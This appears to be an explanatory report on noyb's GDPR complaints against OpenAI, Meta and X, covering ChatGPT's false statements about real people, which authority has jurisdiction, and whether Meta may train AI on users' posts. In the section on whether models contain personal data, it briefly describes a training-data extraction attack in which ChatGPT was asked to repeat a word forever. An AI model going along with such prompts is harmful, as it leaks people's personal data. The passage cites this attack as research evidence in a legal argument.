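# noyb and GDPR litigation against generative AI companies

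## What noyb is and how it brings cases

noyb, short for "none of your business", is a nonprofit organisation in Vienna that brings legal cases over breaches of European data protection law. Its formal name is the European Center for Digital Rights. Nearly all of its work rests on one law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect across the EU in May 2018 and also applies in Norway. Since 2024 noyb has used that law against generative AI companies: against OpenAI over false statements by ChatGPT about real people, and against Meta and X over the use of people's data to train AI models. It also campaigns against a proposal to relax the GDPR for AI developers.

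The Austrian lawyer Max Schrems founded noyb in 2017. He was already known for a case in which the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the EU, struck down the Safe Harbor agreement in 2015. Safe Harbor had let companies send Europeans' data to the United States. In 2020, the court annulled Safe Harbor's successor, Privacy Shield, in a second Schrems case.

At noyb's launch, Schrems argued for a permanent organisation on the grounds that individuals rarely sue, even over obvious violations, because they have to pay if they lose, according to *Schrems moves from dismantling to assembling with new NGO*, an article from the IAPP, the association of privacy professionals. The article also reported that noyb would not come into existence unless supporters put up €250,000 by a deadline.

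noyb is still a small organisation. Its *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists 20 staff and 5,400 supporting members. In 2025 it received €1,558,856 and spent €1,278,225, about 80% of it on staff. About three quarters of the income came from supporting members' fees and single donations, and most of the rest came from project grants and institutional funders, including the Austrian social affairs ministry. Schrems manages the organisation without pay.

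### The law behind the cases

The GDPR covers personal data, meaning any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. Most of its duties fall on the controller, the company or body that decides why and how to process the data. "Processing" includes almost anything done with data, from collecting and storing it to feeding it into a model.

A controller needs a legal basis to process personal data, and Article 6(1) offers six: the person's consent, a contract with that person, a legal obligation, the protection of someone's life, a public task, and legitimate interest. The disputes over AI training are mostly about the choice between consent and legitimate interest. Consent is a freely given "yes" before the processing starts. Legitimate interest lets a controller go ahead without asking, as long as the person's interests and rights do not outweigh the controller's interests.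 noyb gives the example of a bank's security cameras. A thief will not consent to being filmed, but the bank may still have a legitimate interest in filming. Article 9 sets stricter conditions for sensitive data, such as information about health or sexual orientation, and a company will often need explicit consent to process it.

People also have rights against the controller. They can demand a copy of their data and information about where the data came from, who received them and for what purpose. They can have wrong data corrected and, in certain circumstances, have data erased. Where a company relies on legitimate interest, they have a right to object, which in practice is an opt-out. National data protection authorities (DPAs) enforce these rules. They can order a company to change or stop what it is doing, and can fine it up to 4% of its worldwide annual turnover or €20 million, whichever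 is higher.

### The path of a complaint

On 25 May 2018, the day the GDPR took effect, noyb filed one of its first complaints, against Facebook. It alleged what it called "forced consent", because users had to accept new terms to keep using the service. The complainant was formally a user, since Article 80(1) allows a person to mandate a nonprofit to complain on their behalf. Each such complaint therefore concerns an individual whose data the company has processed.

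That individual can complain to the authority in their own country, but another country's authority may lead the case. Under the GDPR's one-stop-shop rule, the authority in the country where a company has its main EU establishment leads cross-border cases. Ireland's Data Protection Commission (the Irish DPC) is the lead authority for Facebook, OpenAI and X, so the Facebook complaint went to Dublin.

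The lead authority investigates and sends a draft decision to the other authorities concerned, any of which can raise a "relevant and reasoned" objection. If the lead authority does not accept an objection, the dispute goes to the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), in which all the national authorities sit. The board normally has a month to decide by a two-thirds majority. Its chair can add a second month, and after that a simple majority is enough. The lead authority must follow the board's decision.

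In the Facebook case, the Irish DPC circulated its draft in 2021, and several authorities objected. In December 2022 the EDPB held that Meta, Facebook's owner, had used personal data for advertising without a valid legal basis. The DPC then fined Meta a total of €395 million in January 2023 for violations on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp.

The EDPB had also told the Irish DPC to investigate Meta's use of sensitive data, and the Irish DPC sued the EDPB in response. The EU's General Court dismissed the case in January 2025, more than six and a half years after the original complaint.

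Companies and complainants can both appeal an authority's decision in the national courts, and a complainant can also sue an authority that fails to decide in time. National courts can refer questions about the meaning of the GDPR to the Court of Justice. Instead of going through a regulator, a complainant can also sue the company directly. According to noyb's *How we work*, this usually costs more but avoids the cross-border procedure.

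A new EU regulation on how authorities handle cross-border cases will apply from April 2027. noyb lobbied for changes to it and expects the final version to make cases more complex rather than faster.

### How noyb chooses its cases

noyb distinguishes between standard-setting cases and enforcement actions. A standard-setting case concerns a point on which the law is unclear, and the aim is a ruling from the Court of Justice or the EDPB that will bind everyone afterwards. In an enforcement action noyb considers the law clear and simply wants a national authority to apply it. These often come in bulk. In 2020 noyb filed 101 complaints about data transfers to the United States, and from 2021 it filed hundreds about cookie banners, the pop-ups that ask website visitors to accept tracking. The complaints over AI training have something of both types: noyb filed them in many countries at once,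 but on a question that no high court had settled.

noyb now describes collective redress as its main new approach to enforcement. In this EU procedure, an approved nonprofit, called a qualified entity, can seek an injunction against an unlawful practice or claim damages for many people at once. noyb has had this status in Austria and Ireland since 2024 (*Annual Report 2024 out now!*, 2025) and can bring such actions in any EU country. Its first project concerns CRIF, a credit agency that scores the creditworthiness of millions of people in Austria. More than 2,400 people let noyb obtain their CRIF data so that it could test whether the scores are statistically reliable before deciding whether to sue. noyb has also threatened Meta with a collective action over AI training.

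noyb gets ideas for cases from supporters, whistleblowers, the general public and its own lawyers. The lawyers ask how many people a case would affect, how likely it is to succeed and how much it would achieve relative to its cost. Because noyb relies on donations, it cannot afford to lose many cases, and it also worries that a loss could set back privacy more generally. It therefore tends to target the largest companies and the most common practices. When planning a case, it compares authorities and courts by their fees, speed and expertise, and considers who the complainant should be.

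### Whose complaint is it?

The main criticism of noyb's model concerns that last choice. The right to complain belongs to individuals, but noyb often picks the target first and then finds an individual. Belgium's authority concluded that this could be an abuse of the law.

The test case was a complaint about the cookie banner of VRT, the Flemish public broadcaster. noyb filed it in Austria in August 2021 on behalf of a person who had been a trainee at noyb when the cookie project began. The Austrian data protection authority (DPA) passed it to the Belgian DPA in 2023. In March 2025, a Brussels appeal court ruled that noyb had abused the right to complain in a similar case against the news publisher Mediahuis. Partly because of this ruling, the Belgian DPA dismissed 16 other cookie complaints that year and drafted a decision to dismiss the VRT complaint as well (Belgian DPA, 2026).

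Under EU case law, a person abuses a rule if they meet its formal conditions without fulfilling its purpose and have created those conditions artificially to gain an advantage. The Belgian authority thought noyb's conduct met both tests. noyb had used software to generate near-identical complaints, chosen the websites itself, and asked trainees and staff whether they wanted to be complainants. In the authority's view, the person should initiate a mandate, not the organisation. It also pointed to Article 80(2), which lets EU countries allow organisations to complain without a mandate. Because neither Austria nor Belgium has allowed this, noyb appeared to be giving itself a power that both legislatures had withheld.

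Austria's authority objected. It argued that organisations like noyb exist to protect people's data and that no other authority had treated the cookie complaints as abusive. It added that a complaint about a website needs screenshots and log files from the moment of the visit, which are hard to get without preparation. Even if the person visited the site on purpose, it argued, that would not make an unlawful banner lawful.

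The dispute went to the EDPB, which sided with Austria on 28 May 2026. EDPB's *Binding Decision 1/2026* (2026) accepts much of the Belgian account of the facts, including noyb's leading role and its use of automation. But nobody disputed the validity of the mandate the individual had given noyb, and the complaint served the purpose of the right to complain by bringing an alleged violation to a regulator. The board found no concrete evidence that noyb had put the wishes of its board or donors ahead of the complainant's interests, and nobody had shown that the complainant wanted compensation or another financial benefit. The burden of proof lay with the Belgian authority, and the EDPB ordered it to examine the complaint on its merits. The authority formally agreed to do so in July 2026, so five years after the complaint there was still no ruling on the banner itself.

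McCann FitzGerald's *EDPB Decision Opens Floodgates to Activist Driven Complaints* (2026) warned that any activist group could now copy the method on a large scale, and that many businesses would find this model of enforcement "deeply troubling". The Irish law firm is probably right that regulators will find it harder to reject such complaints, but "floodgates" seems too strong. The EDPB decided on the evidence in one file, and authorities can still refuse a complaint if they can prove it is abusive. In March 2026, for example, the Court of Justice accepted that a request for access to one's data can be abusive if its purpose is to manufacture a claim for damages.

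The criticism is strongest for noyb's mass complaints about cookie banners, where almost any visitor could have been the complainant. It is weak for cases like noyb's second complaint against OpenAI, filed on behalf of a Norwegian man who asked ChatGPT about himself and was falsely told that he had murdered two of his children.

### The record so far

As of 27 October 2026, noyb reported 890 cases on its website, 408 of them still pending. It says its work has led to about €2 billion in fines. That is a large share of all GDPR fines, which totalled around €6.11 billion up to 1 March 2026, according to the *GDPR Enforcement Tracker Report* (2026) by the international law firm CMS. The comparison is rough, partly because noyb's figure includes a fine under the EU's separate ePrivacy rules.

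Three fines account for about 94% of the total on noyb's published list: €1.2 billion against Meta in 2023 for sending Europeans' data to the United States, the €395 million against Meta described above, and €325 million against Google in 2025 for advertisements in Gmail inboxes. Many of the fines remain uncollected because appeals are pending. Any money collected goes to the state concerned, not to noyb or the complainants.

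noyb calculated that an average of only 1.3% of cases before data protection authorities ended in a fine between 2018 and 2023. In Ireland, whose authority leads the cases against OpenAI, Meta and X, the figure was 0.26%. None of the fines on noyb's list concerns generative AI.

noyb has also filed some smaller complaints connected with AI. In June 2025 it complained to the Austrian authority about "AI Icebreakers", a feature in the friend-finding section of the dating app Bumble that uses ChatGPT to write opening messages. According to noyb's *Bumble's AI icebreakers are mainly breaking EU law* (2025), Bumble fed users' profiles into the system without consent, behind a banner whose "Okay" button suggested that it was asking for permission. The complaint was still pending when noyb published its 2025 annual report. In October 2026 noyb filed five complaints in four countries against Scale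 AI, a US company whose Outlier platform pays freelancers to write prompts and rank chatbot answers. It alleges that Outlier tracked these workers with advertising tools, made them go through repeated biometric identity checks and ignored their requests for their data. Scale AI called the claims unfounded and inaccurate, and said that Outlier discloses its practices to contributors and requires their consent, as Rijo (2026), in *Scale AI faces 5 GDPR complaints over tracking of Outlier AI trainers*, reported. The complaints describe Scale AI as having no main establishment in the EU, so the one-stop-shop does not apply and each national authority can handle its own case.

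## The complaints against OpenAI over false statements by ChatGPT

noyb filed its first complaint against OpenAI in Austria in April 2024 and its second in Norway in March 2025. Both rely on the accuracy principle in Article 5(1)(d) GDPR. Under this rule personal data must be accurate, and a controller must take every reasonable step to correct or erase data that are not. The Austrian and Norwegian authorities passed the cases to the Irish DPC, and no decision in either had become public by early December 2026.

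### The wrong birthday

The Austrian complaint concerns a small mistake about a public figure's birthday. When asked for the date, ChatGPT repeatedly gave a wrong one instead of answering that it lacked the information. noyb did not name the person, but *Meta archnemesis turns his attention to OpenAI's 'hallucinations'* (Meyer, 2024) reported that Schrems confirmed he was the complainant. "Hallucination" is the usual term for a false statement that a model presents as true.

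Schrems asked OpenAI to correct or erase the date and to tell him what data it held about him. According to noyb's *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can’t correct it* (2024), OpenAI replied that it could not correct the date. It could block output on prompts such as those containing his name, but only by blocking all information about him. noyb also says that OpenAI disclosed nothing about the data it processed, their sources or their recipients. noyb therefore invoked the right of access in Article 15 as well as the accuracy principle. It asked the Austrian DPA to investigate how OpenAI keeps personal data accurate, order the company to answer the access request and comply with the GDPR, and impose a fine.

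noyb's argument went well beyond one birthday. Its lawyer Maartje de Graaf said that if a system cannot produce accurate and transparent results, companies cannot use it to generate data about individuals. If a regulator accepted that in full, it is hard to see how any current chatbot could answer questions about people, since all of them make some mistakes.

### The false murder story

The error in the Norwegian case was far more serious. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, who has no public role, asked ChatGPT who he was. It answered that two of his sons, aged seven and ten, had died in a pond near their home in Trondheim in December 2020, and that a court had sentenced him to 21 years in prison for murdering them and trying to murder his third son.

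Nobody has ever accused Holmen of a crime, but he does come from Trondheim and have three sons. The age gap between the two boys in the story was also close to the real one, according to noyb's complaint (2025). These details make it much easier for someone who knows him to assume the story is about him, and perhaps to believe it.

The Norwegian complaint is narrower than the Austrian one and alleges only a breach of Article 5(1)(d). noyb asked the Norwegian authority, Datatilsynet, to order OpenAI to delete the output and "fine-tune" its model so that it produces accurate results about Holmen. It also requested a temporary restriction on processing his data during the investigation and suggested a fine. Holmen had complained to OpenAI himself, but noyb says he received a template answer.

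noyb acknowledged that OpenAI had since released a model that searches the web, which made the same false answer less likely. It pointed out, however, that the original conversation still existed.

### Why a false answer is hard to correct

A company can correct a wrong birthday in its customer database by changing the entry, but a large language model has no such entry. During training, the developer repeatedly adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, so that the model gets better at predicting the next word in a text. Whatever the model retains about a person is spread across these weights, along with everything else it retains. When it retains little about someone, it will often still generate a plausible continuation.

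The training data are also hard to search. According to the Irish DPC's *Record of Amicable Resolution* (2025), which concerns another person's complaint, OpenAI said that its training data are unstructured and not indexed by person. The company said it could search for a specific identifier, such as an email address, but this would not find every mention of someone.

Developers have several ways to deal with a false statement:

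| Method | What it changes | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
| Output filter | Blocks answers containing certain names or phrases | The weights. The filter may also block true statements and affect people with the same name |
| Web search | Gives the model current web pages to use in its answer | The weights. The model can still misread a page or answer without searching |
| Fine-tuning | Adjusts the weights using extra examples | Much of what the model learned before. A differently worded question may bring back the error |
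| Machine unlearning | Adjusts the weights to remove the effect of selected data | Often traces of those data |
| Retraining | Creates new weights from a training set without the data | Old copies of the model, and the general tendency to make things up |

Filters are the crudest of these tools. In December 2024, Ars Technica reported that ChatGPT broke off its answer whenever it was about to write certain names. One was Brian Hood, an Australian mayor whom it had earlier falsely described as having gone to prison for bribery. The filter blocks the false statement, but it also keeps ChatGPT from answering legitimate questions about anyone named Brian Hood.

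Unlearning, the technique that seems closest to what the GDPR means by erasure, is not yet reliable. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang et al., 2025) found that models retained an average of 21% of the knowledge targeted for removal after unlearning with methods designed to keep the model useful. Storing the weights at lower precision, a routine way to make a model cheaper to run, raised the figure to 83%, which means that in these cases the unlearning had mostly hidden the knowledge.

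Unlearning and retraining remove the influence of particular documents, but there was probably never a document saying that Holmen had killed his sons. The model seems to have generated the story from general patterns, so there may be nothing specific to remove. Fine-tuning, which noyb requested, could improve the model's answer to "Who is Arve Hjalmar Holmen?", but OpenAI would have to do this separately for each person who complained. Web search is probably the most useful fix in practice, because it gives the model something to check its answer against, but it does not satisfy noyb's demand for a correction to the model itself.

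### Does a model contain personal data?

Whether the GDPR can require changes to a model's weights depends partly on whether they contain personal data. The data protection authority of the German city-state of Hamburg argued in a July 2024 discussion paper that they do not, because a model stores fragments of words and mathematical relationships between them, which no longer carry information about an identifiable person. On this view, storing a model is not processing personal data, and people cannot demand access to the model or correction of it. They can still make such demands about a chatbot's inputs and outputs.

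The main evidence against this view is that researchers have made models reproduce their training data. In 2023, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues spent about $200 on queries to ChatGPT and recovered more than 10,000 passages from its training data, some containing people's contact details (*Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*). One of their methods was to ask ChatGPT to repeat a word forever. The Hamburg authority knew of such attacks but thought they would often take disproportionate effort.

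The EDPB took a middle position in its *Opinion 28/2024* in December 2024, after the Irish DPC asked for guidance. It said that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous and that authorities must assess each case. For a model to count as anonymous, the likelihood that someone could extract personal data about people in the training set directly from the model must be insignificant, and so must the likelihood that someone could obtain such data through queries, intentionally or not. Both assessments must take into account all the means that someone is reasonably likely to use.

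According to DLA Piper (2026), the French authority, CNIL, expects developers to do this analysis whenever they train a model on personal data, whatever the result. That puts the burden on the developer, and the extraction research suggests that a large general-purpose model would have trouble passing the test.

noyb could win both complaints without showing that a model's weights contain personal data, because the complaints concern output, and even the Hamburg paper accepts that people can challenge output. The dispute over weights matters more for the remedy. If they contain no personal data, a regulator would find it harder to order changes to the model, and a filter might be enough.

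Invented output may still fall under the GDPR. According to Meyerdierks and Jansen (2026), in *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals*, whether a hallucination counts as personal data depends on whether it appears factual or fictional. A requested short story about a murderer with a common name would be a hard case. Holmen's case is much easier because he asked a factual question and the answer included his full name and hometown.

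### Is a disclaimer enough?

OpenAI warns users that output "may not always be accurate" and, because machine learning is probabilistic, may not reflect real people or facts. noyb treats this warning as an admission that the model cannot comply with Article 5(1)(d).

The wording of that article gives OpenAI a possible defence. A controller must correct or erase data that are inaccurate "having regard to the purposes for which they are processed". OpenAI could argue that the purpose of a language model is to generate likely text, and that users who have read the warning will not treat the model as a reference work. The article also requires only "reasonable" steps. If no reliable method exists for correcting one fact inside a model, a warning, a filter and web search might together meet that requirement.

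An EDPB task force on ChatGPT considered the first point in a May 2024 report. It accepted that the purpose of training is not necessarily to provide accurate information, but noted that users are likely to take statements about people as factual. It concluded that warnings about unreliable output help with transparency but are not enough to comply with the accuracy principle. These views were preliminary and do not bind the Irish DPC. They seem right, though, because OpenAI offers ChatGPT as a way to find things out, and a general warning does not help a person whom ChatGPT falsely describes as a murderer.

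Reasonable steps are harder to define, and they may differ between the two cases. OpenAI might reasonably do more to prevent false accusations of serious crimes than to prevent wrong birthdays. It could also train the model to answer "I don't know", and noyb made roughly this point about Schrems's date of birth. Such training would not require OpenAI to find and edit individual facts.

### San Francisco or Dublin

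Before considering these questions, the authorities had to establish which of them was in charge. noyb wanted to keep both cases away from Ireland, and in the Norwegian complaint it argued that the one-stop-shop did not apply. It directed the complaint against the US company OpenAI OpCo, which it believed actually runs the model. It described OpenAI's Dublin office as probably a "pro forma" operation in a shared building, set up to benefit from the Irish DPC's "protection by inaction". A LinkedIn search had found only 22 employees there, mostly in sales and customer support. noyb also argued that even if the Irish company made some decisions, the two companies would be joint controllers, and that a complainant may choose to pursue only one of them.

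Neither authority acted on this argument. On 23 May 2024, less than a month after noyb filed, the Austrian DPA said that it would send the case to Ireland if conciliation failed, according to noyb's log of the case, *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*. In June, OpenAI sent Schrems a new answer to his access request, which noyb considered incomplete. In July, the authority issued a notice on a settlement and gave noyb two weeks to challenge it, and noyb raised procedural and substantive objections. On 6 September, the authority decided that the case was not for Austria alone. The complaint reached a complaint-handling unit at the Irish DPC on 20 January 2025, almost nine months after noyb had filed it.

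The Norwegian case moved faster. On 30 June 2025, about three months after filing the complaint, noyb recorded that the Irish DPC had become the lead authority. According to Meyerdierks and Jansen, the DPC was still handling the case in October 2026.

noyb's argument is stronger than these outcomes suggest. In February 2024 the EDPB said in its *Opinion 04/2024* that a company's central office in the EU counts as its main establishment only if it makes the decisions about the purposes and means of processing and has the power to implement them. If those decisions are made outside the EU, the one-stop-shop does not apply. And in October 2025 the Austrian DPA itself decided a similar point in noyb's favour. In a case about Microsoft 365 Education, software that schools use, it found that Microsoft's US parent was responsible, not the Irish subsidiary, and ruled on the complaint itself.

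OpenAI may be able to argue, however, that the EDPB's opinion does not apply to it. The opinion interprets a definition written for companies with establishments in several EU countries. The GDPR also gives the lead to the authority where a company has its "single establishment", and does not explicitly say that this establishment must make the decisions.

### The Italian fine

noyb had cited Italy as an example of an authority that did not defer to Dublin. In March 2024 the Italian authority, the Garante, opened an investigation into OpenAI's video generator Sora without applying the one-stop-shop. In November that year it fined OpenAI €15 million over the launch of ChatGPT. Among other violations, it found that OpenAI had not identified a legal basis before training its models, had not put age checks in place and had failed to report a data breach. A breach of the accuracy principle was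 not on the list.

On 18 March 2026 the Tribunale Ordinario di Roma (2026), the Court of Rome, annulled the decision. The judge considered only the first of OpenAI's ten objections, which was that the Garante had no jurisdiction. OpenAI had no establishment in the EU when ChatGPT launched in November 2022. It created its Irish subsidiary in March 2023, and the Irish DPC formally recognised the subsidiary on 15 February 2024. The Garante had already opened its case by then, but did not issue the fine until nearly nine months later.

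The Garante argued that it could still punish violations that had ended before that February, and that it had sent the continuing ones to Ireland. The judge disagreed, relying on a 2019 EDPB opinion under which a pending case moves to the new lead authority if a company sets up a main or single establishment before a final decision. The opinion describes the issue as arising "mainly" with continuing violations, from which she inferred that it could also arise with completed ones. Otherwise, she reasoned, a court would have to examine the substance of each violation to find out who could rule on it. She also noted that other authorities had transferred their OpenAI files to Ireland.

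Christakis and Monga (2026), in *Establish, Then Escape?*, argue that the court excluded the Italian authority without showing that the Irish one could act. A lead authority's power comes from the company's establishment in its country, but OpenAI's Irish subsidiary did not yet exist at the time of the conduct, which included the 72-hour period for reporting its March 2023 data breach. If Ireland cannot punish this earlier conduct either, nobody can, and other companies could escape pending fines by opening an EU office in time. The law firm ADVANT Nctm, by contrast, presumes in *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order* (2026) that the Irish DPC will take up the alleged violations.

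Christakis and Monga have the stronger argument about the missing step, since the court explained at length why Italy lost the case but said very little about what Ireland gained. Whether this leaves a real gap will depend on what the Irish DPC does and perhaps on the Court of Justice, to which they suggest the question could go. When PPC Land's *How Europe’s AI privacy rules are being gamed* (2026) appeared in June, the Garante could still appeal to Italy's highest court.

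The ruling is a limited setback for noyb. The group filed both complaints after the DPC had recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary, so the possible gap for earlier conduct matters less to these complaints. The judge also did not reject noyb's main argument. The Garante had accepted that the DPC was the lead authority from February 2024, so the court did not need to examine whether anyone in Dublin makes decisions about ChatGPT.

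### What a complainant can get in Ireland

The DPC's *Record of Amicable Resolution* describes a complaint that gives some idea of what to expect. In June 2023 a person asked OpenAI for all the personal data it had used to train its models, its legal basis for doing so and the names of those it had exchanged the data with. Dissatisfied with the answer, the person complained in October to the Dutch authority, which passed the case to Ireland in April 2024. The DPC wrote to OpenAI that September.

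OpenAI then provided a copy of the personal data it held, the categories of data it had processed and information about how it trains its models. The person was still unhappy and also objected to the use of their data for training. OpenAI answered that it had not found their email address in the training data. It promised to filter their verified personal data out of future training runs and not to train on content from their account.

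The DPC asked the complainant to say if this was unsatisfactory. It received no reply, treated the complaint as resolved and withdrawn, and signed the record on 9 May 2025, almost two years after the original request. The complainant had obtained real concessions, but they covered only account data, identifiers that OpenAI could search for, and future training. OpenAI did not change the existing model, and the DPC did not rule on whether the company had broken the law.

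Most of the cross-border complaints that Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) concluded in 2025 ended in amicable resolutions (163 of 208), and only six ended in decisions, according to Matheson's *DPC Publishes Annual Report 2025* (2026).

The DPC has shown little public interest in the accuracy of chatbots. Its annual report for 2025 lists no new inquiry into OpenAI, although it did review ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks for users, and got OpenAI to give users clearer information before the tool's European launch. The DPC's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026), a report on five years of supervising AI, has separate chapters on transparency, legal basis and the right to object, among other topics, but none on accuracy. The *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalized intelligence tools* (2026), issued on 4 December, deals only with training and announces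 that several companies have agreed not to train AI on private messages.

noyb is unlikely to let its complaints lapse through silence, so the DPC may eventually have to decide them. The Austrian and Norwegian authorities could then object to its drafts.

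## The complaints against Meta and X over training AI on users' data

The complaints noyb filed against Meta and X concern the use of people's posts to train a model, whereas its OpenAI complaints concern a chatbot's answers. In early June 2024, Meta told European users of Facebook and Instagram that its privacy policy would change on 26 June. Users who followed the links in the notice found that Meta planned to use their content to develop AI. Meta relied on legitimate interest rather than consent, and offered users a form for objecting.

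### Eleven complaints and a pause

noyb complained on 6 June in Austria, Belgium, France, Germany, Greece, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands, Norway, Poland and Spain. In its announcement, noyb (2024) said that the new policy would let Meta use almost everything it had collected since 2007, including non-public data and the contents of dormant accounts, for an undefined "AI technology". The only exception seemed to be chats between individuals. On 10 June Meta described a narrower plan. It would train its Llama models only on public content and leave out content from users under 18. Meta said it needed this material to reflect the "languages, geography and cultural references" of its European users, according to ABC News' *Facebook owner Meta seeks to train AI model on European data*.

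noyb had asked the authorities for an urgency procedure. This is an exception to the one-stop-shop, which Article 66 GDPR allows when people's rights need urgent protection. An authority other than the Irish DPC can then impose a temporary ban in its own country for up to three months and ask the EDPB for a fast decision that applies everywhere. noyb argued that the case was urgent because training would start within three weeks and Meta offered no way to remove data afterwards.

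noyb pointed out that the EDPB had already issued two urgent decisions concerning Meta, but they are a mixed precedent. In 2021 the board declined to order final measures that Hamburg's authority had requested over WhatsApp data. In 2023 it extended a Norwegian ban on Meta's behavioural advertising to the whole European Economic Area (the EU plus Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein).

On 14 June 2024, eight days after the complaints, the Irish DPC announced that Meta would pause its plan. Fortune (2024) later attributed the pause to noyb's legal action, while Privacy Laws & Business' *Ireland, Hamburg DPAs take action on Meta's AI training model* credited the Irish DPC, with support from Hamburg's authority.

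The second account fits the evidence better. Meta had informed the DPC of its plan in March, and it said it was postponing the training because of feedback from regulators. Norway's authority had publicly called the plan's legality "doubtful" two days before noyb filed, and a German consumer group had also sent Meta a warning letter. The DPC asked Meta to wait, though noyb probably added to the pressure, since eleven authorities now had a complaint to answer.

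On 9 August the Austrian authority refused noyb's request for an urgency procedure, according to noyb's case log, *C081-06 Meta Platforms Ireland Limited*. The authority said that Meta had already paused its training plans and that a complainant has no right to demand such a procedure. The second reason also applies to other cases, so noyb can ask for an urgency procedure but cannot force an authority to start one. Three weeks later the authority sent the complaint to Ireland.

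### Does Meta need consent?

In *Opinion 28/2024*, the EDPB accepted that legitimate interest can be a legal basis for training AI models, but only if the developer's interest is lawful, clearly described and real, the processing is necessary for that interest, and people's interests and rights do not outweigh it.

noyb's attack on Meta's interest was strongest in 2024, when the privacy policy gave no clear purpose. Schrems said that "AI technology" could mean anything from a chatbot to a killer drone. Meta has since described its aims more specifically, as an assistant that answers questions, helps with planning and writing, and produces images and audio, all adapted to regional habits. That is probably enough. A commercial interest can be legitimate, and the EDPB itself used a conversational assistant as an example.

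noyb also relies on a 2023 judgment in which the Court of Justice rejected legitimate interest as a basis for Meta's personalised advertising. But the court did so mainly because users' interests prevailed, not because advertising could never be a legitimate interest. The judgment therefore helps noyb more on the third test than on the first.

On necessity, noyb argues that Meta could ask users for consent. In its announcement of the 2025 cease-and-desist letter, noyb said that the consent of 10% of users would clearly be enough for a model to learn European languages. It added that OpenAI and the French company Mistral had built better models without access to social media data. The Norwegian Consumer Council (Forbrukerrådet, 2025) also told Meta that it had not shown that the processing was necessary. Meta replies that asking everyone for consent would be disproportionate and that it needs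 users' posts for regional knowledge.

The EDPB's version of this test is whether a less intrusive method would work as well and whether the amount of personal data is proportionate. noyb has a good point about quantity. The comparison with other developers is less convincing, because they collect huge amounts of web text that also contains personal data, usually without telling the people concerned. Consent would not solve everything either, because users can agree only for themselves, and their posts may also describe friends, relatives and colleagues.

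In 2025 noyb commissioned the Gallup Institute to survey 1,000 Meta users in Germany, and 7% said they wanted Meta to use their data for AI training. With a random sample of that size, the margin of error would be about 1.6 percentage points. The result suggests that Meta would have trouble getting consent, which may explain why it prefers an opt-out. But the result is also a problem for noyb, because 7% is below the 10% that noyb had called clearly sufficient. As noyb expects, some users who do not actively want the training might still agree to it if Meta explained the conditions well.

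The survey would also have limits as evidence in court. noyb paid for it while threatening to sue, so a judge would want to see how Gallup chose the participants and worded the questions. More importantly, the legal test concerns what users could reasonably expect, and people often expect things they do not want. A 2025 survey also cannot establish what someone expected when posting a holiday photo in 2012.

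Those expectations are central to the third test, the balancing test. The EDPB told authorities to consider whether the data were public, the person's relationship with the company, where the data came from and which privacy settings were available. Information in a privacy policy is not enough by itself to make training foreseeable. Developers can shift the balance in their favour with safeguards, such as removing identifying details or letting people object well before training begins.

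noyb has several objections on this point:

- **Old posts.** Meta wanted to use material that people had published long before they could have heard of generative AI.
- **Late objections.** Meta lets people object only to future training. noyb says that this unlawfully limits their right to object, and that people will probably be unable to have their data corrected or erased later.
- **Sensitive data.** Article 9 does not include legitimate interest among its exceptions, and noyb says Meta has admitted that it cannot separate sensitive data from the rest.
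- **Open models.** Meta has published Llama models for anyone to download. Once that happens, Meta can hardly recall or update the copies.

People who never signed up may still appear in other people's posts. Pesch (2025) pointed out in *AI hot mess* that these non-users had no means of objecting to such posts. Users who do object are only partly protected, because Meta's information page says the company may still train on data about them that other users have shared publicly.

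Meta argues that its safeguards make the harm small. It removes some identifying details, breaks the material into tokens (the short pieces of text that a model processes) and says that a model is extremely unlikely to produce a private individual's data. A separate dispute, which also arises in the OpenAI cases, is whether the finished model contains personal data. That dispute matters less for training, because Meta does not deny that it processes personal data when it feeds users' posts into the model.

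The Data Protection Commission (DPC) chose to address Meta's AI training through safeguards and did not formally decide that the training was lawful. Meta sent the DPC a revised plan after the EDPB's opinion. According to the *DPC statement on Meta AI* of 21 May 2025, the DPC consulted the other authorities and made recommendations, and Meta responded with "significant" improvements, including a better objection form. The DPC also told Meta to report by October 2025 on how well its safeguards worked, as the Law Society of Ireland's *Meta to report to DPC on AI-model training* (2025) noted. The DPC did not list Meta's AI training among the new inquiries it announced that year.

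### The restart and the Cologne ruling

Meta announced on 14 April 2025 that it would start training on 27 May. It planned to use adults' public content and people's interactions with its AI features. Those interactions can include private material. Pesch noted, for example, that Meta reserved the right to train on messages that someone in a chat chose to share with its AI.

On 14 May noyb sent Meta a cease-and-desist letter, which it described as a formal settlement proposal. As a qualified entity, noyb can seek an injunction outside Ireland without waiting for the DPC. noyb said that if it won, Meta would have to delete any unlawfully trained system, including an entire model in which European and other data were mixed. The EDPB's opinion gives this some support, since it says authorities may order the deletion of a model in serious cases. A court would still have to find such an order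 proportionate.

Verbraucherzentrale NRW, the consumer association of the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia, had already applied to the Higher Regional Court of Cologne on 12 May for an interim injunction. It challenged only the use of public content, not the use of interactions with Meta's AI. The court heard the case on 22 May and rejected the application the next day.

The judges found it more likely than not that Meta needed the data for a regionally adapted AI. They did not consider anonymised or synthetic data a reliable alternative. They also refused to make Meta justify every item in the training set, reasoning that such a requirement would prevent any developer from relying on legitimate interest, even though the EDPB had said developers could do so.

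The court agreed with noyb's side on the balance of interests more than the result suggests. It held that users could expect AI training only for posts published from 26 June 2024, when Meta had first intended to start. It still allowed Meta to use older posts because users had about six weeks to object or make their posts private. This reasoning depends heavily on people noticing the announcement and acting on it, so it is clearly weak for dormant accounts, an issue noyb had raised in 2024.

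The court also acknowledged that people mentioned in someone else's account could not protect themselves. But it considered the intrusion fairly small because the posts were already public, Meta had removed some identifiers, and a detail that appears only once is likely to get lost in a very large dataset. It declined to consider later misuse of the AI, saying that people could bring separate cases. Pesch objected that the judgment does not mention Llama, although the risks to individuals depend on what the model is and who can use it. The omission is serious because noyb's concern about downloadable models is that later legal action may come too late.

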